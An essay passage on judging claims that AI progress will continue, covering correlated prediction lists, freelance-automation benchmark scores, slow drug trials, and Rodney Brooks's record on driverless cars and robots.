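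### The wish-list argument

People imply the wish-list argument more often than they spell it out. The pseudonymous blogger theahura comes close to spelling it out in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026). Theahura has yet to hear a reason why AI couldn't do any particular thing a human can, and suggests automating the remaining tasks by paying enough people to record themselves doing each one, then adding the recordings to the next training run. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that within two years developers might build an AI that can create its own successor, and that this would bring even more advances.

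Theahura's method requires the next training run to produce a better model, and Clark's advances come from a system that nobody has built yet. Using these predictions to show that progress will continue is therefore circular. The same is true of any predicted application that needs better models. Applications that don't need them belong to the backlog and could arrive after the frontier has stopped for good, so they don't show that progress will continue either.

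Theahura might answer that the burden of proof has shifted, because AI has already done so many things people thought it couldn't. That is a better argument, but its evidence is AI's past achievements, so a list of applications still to come doesn't strengthen it.

A list of future applications mostly shows what people want. In the 1950s, enthusiasts hoped for nuclear-powered cars, aircraft, ships and submarines, as well as electricity too cheap to meter. The submarines worked very well, but Ford built only a scale model of a nuclear car, and the American government cancelled its nuclear aircraft in 1961. Adding nuclear trains to the list would have made nuclear power seem more promising, but it would not have made any of these applications more likely.

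### Twenty predictions at 80% each

Some people feel that a long list must be safe because even if a few items fail, the rest will succeed. If a list has 20 items, each with an 80% chance of coming true, then on average 16 will. If the items are independent, the chance that all 20 come true is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, and the chance that ten or fewer do is about 0.3%.

But the items aren't independent, because many depend on AI continuing to improve. Suppose progress has a 90% chance of continuing. Each item has an 85% chance of coming true if it does, and 35% if it stalls. The average is still

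0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%

so a forecaster who looked at one item at a time wouldn't notice any difference. The list as a whole is much riskier:

| | Independent items | Items that depend on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that come true | 16 | 16 |
| Chance that all 20 come true | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Chance that ten or fewer come true | 0.3% | 9.5% |

If progress stalls, only about seven of the 20 applications succeed. On a list of 200, about 70 would succeed in a stall, but the chance of a stall would still be 10%, because that figure is an input to the calculation. Seven or 70 successes might also look like a triumph, so good news can continue after progress has stalled.

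We can learn from predictions that have come true, unlike those still pending. If one of the listed applications succeeds, the chance of a stall falls from 10% to about 4% by Bayes' rule. The chance falls this way only if the application was more likely to succeed with continued progress than with a stall, and if it succeeded after the stall would have begun.

### Weighing one item at a time

To use a list as evidence, a forecaster has to look at how far each item has come.

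| Stage | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Only predicted | A robot that cares for frail people at home | Somebody wants or expects it |
| Shown once | A car driving itself near Munich in the 1980s | A machine can do it in some conditions |
| Reliable at work | Driverless taxis, with some human help | It copes with most ordinary days |
| Profitable | Software that selects online adverts | It earns more than it costs |
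| Already done | Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis | AI had this ability by that date |

The stages fit some items better than others. A proof only has to be found once, so a single success puts it in the last row, but a driverless taxi has to work on every trip, and decades can pass between the first demonstration and a useful service.

The forecaster should then ask who is making the prediction and what they gain from it. A chief executive who is raising money has a reason to promise early dates, and a well-known sceptic has a reputation to protect. Finally, the forecaster should ask whether the item would still happen if today's best model were the last one. If it would, it isn't evidence about whether the frontier will keep advancing.

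Vague wording can hide a failed prediction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. A prediction that "AI will read scans" would count as correct there, even though AI has not replaced radiologists. Hinton has withdrawn his prediction.

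### Freelance projects, from 2.5% to 41.3%

"Automated offices" is usually too vague to test, but the Remote Labor Index measures part of it. The index contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of at least 25 hours each. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

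In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (2025) reported that the best agent completed 2.5% of the benchmark's projects, or six. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, about twice the runner-up's score, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. The original 2.5% was a poor guide to how much office work AI could do 13 months later.

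A simple calculation shows what such a rise could mean for a client. The projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each. Suppose a client always tries the AI first, spends $60 on running it and checking the result, and pays a freelancer the full price if the work isn't good enough. With a success rate p, the average cost is

$60 + (1 − p) × $600

At 2.5%, that comes to $645, so it would be cheaper to hire the freelancer straight away. At 41.3%, it comes to about $412, a saving of nearly a third. Using the AI saves money only when p is above 10%. Under these assumptions, progress from 2.5% to 8% would have had no commercial value, but the next doubling, to 16%, would have made AI worth using. The $60 is an invented figure, and a client who needed an expert to check the work would have a higher threshold.

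Even a score of 100% wouldn't mean that AI could replace these freelancers entirely. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well-defined and fairly self-contained, while a real job also involves finding out what the client wants.

The rise came partly from stronger scaffolding, the software that gives an agent its tools and manages its work. The July results paired it with newer models, according to the announcement quoted in Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Engineers could keep improving scaffolding for some time after the models stopped improving, so the score might go on rising early in a plateau. Even so, a sixteenfold rise in about a year is strong evidence that there was no plateau in 2026.

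### Cures arrive late

Drug discovery includes tasks at very different stages. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins so well that two of its developers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Designing a promising drug is a further step, and showing that it cures people is a much longer one. Narayanan argues that the hard part is clinical trials, which often take thousands of people and 10 to 15 years.

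If so, a drug that AI discovered in 2027 would reach patients between 2037 and 2042. This delay makes new cures one of the least informative items on the usual lists for judging the current state of the frontier. A shortage of AI-designed cures in 2032 would not be a sign that AI had stalled, and new cures could keep arriving into the 2040s even if frontier AI had stopped improving in 2028.

Trials don't have to take that long. In 2020, companies took Covid-19 vaccines from their first volunteers to authorisation in less than a year, because governments paid for everything at once and the disease was so common that results came quickly. But with a disease that develops over decades, researchers may have to wait years to see whether a drug works, however clever the AI that designed it.

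Better AI could help by picking better drug candidates. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new drugs, even if no trial got shorter. That improvement might well require better models, so this way of getting more cures depends on progress at the frontier, unlike building more trial sites or recruiting patients faster.

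### Eighteen broken promises about cars

Driverless cars have the longest public record of the three. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true by then. If these predictions had been independent and each had an 80% chance of coming true, the chance of all 18 failing would have been less than one in a trillion.

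They failed together because they all depended on a car that could handle rare situations without a human, and building one turned out to be much harder than the companies expected. The executives also had similar reasons to be optimistic in public, since each wanted investors and customers to think their company was ahead.

Yet driverless taxis did arrive. Brooks saw a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. By the end of 2025, Waymo was running a service in five American cities and planned to double that number in 2026. In his August essay, Brooks wrote that Waymo was licensed to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

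These taxis still need human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out, but they sent remote staff so many confirmation requests that a backlog built up and stationary cars blocked the streets. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) adds that Waymo pulled back from motorways in May 2026 after safety incidents. Brooks thinks that how often humans have to intervene will decide whether the business makes a profit. On the scale above, driverless taxis are reliable at work in some cities, but not clearly profitable.

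### How well has a sceptic done?

Brooks's own predictions can also be checked, because he published them with dates on January 1, 2018, and has reviewed them every year since. They cover driverless cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He thinks they have held up well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic.

Brooks's clearest miss on the pessimistic side was his prediction that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025, he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't fully count it as a miss, because the cars get help from remote staff and don't always stop where passengers ask. Both objections are accurate, but most passengers would probably say they had taken a driverless taxi.

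Brooks also didn't foresee large language models. He did predict that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from already published research, but he had no idea what it would be. The prediction was correct, since the key paper behind language models had appeared in June 2017, though he calls the date lucky.

Most of Brooks's other predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. These are easier to get right because they fail only if the thing happens before then. For example, he predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so the prediction is safe, although Brooks now considers it wildly optimistic. Someone who knew nothing about AI would have an excellent record for years if they predicted that every hoped-for application would arrive "no earlier than 2036".

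In July 2026 Brooks settled seven predictions early, including one that fewer than 50 of the 100 largest American cities would have driverless taxis before 2028. He agreed to count services with remote human help, which made this prediction less likely to hold. He also ruled out robots that physically help elderly people in several ways, or carry parcels through the front door, before 2028. After more than eight years, nobody had shown a convincing version of either.

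His scepticism has been more accurate about robots than about language models. In January 2026 he wrote that more training doesn't necessarily improve language models, and that the important work was building software to keep them under control. Such software has helped, but the models also improved enormously over the following months. Someone who judged AI by household robots, which failed to master stairs in eight years, would have thought it had already stalled. Over the same eight years, language models went from struggling to write a coherent page to refuting a famous conjecture.
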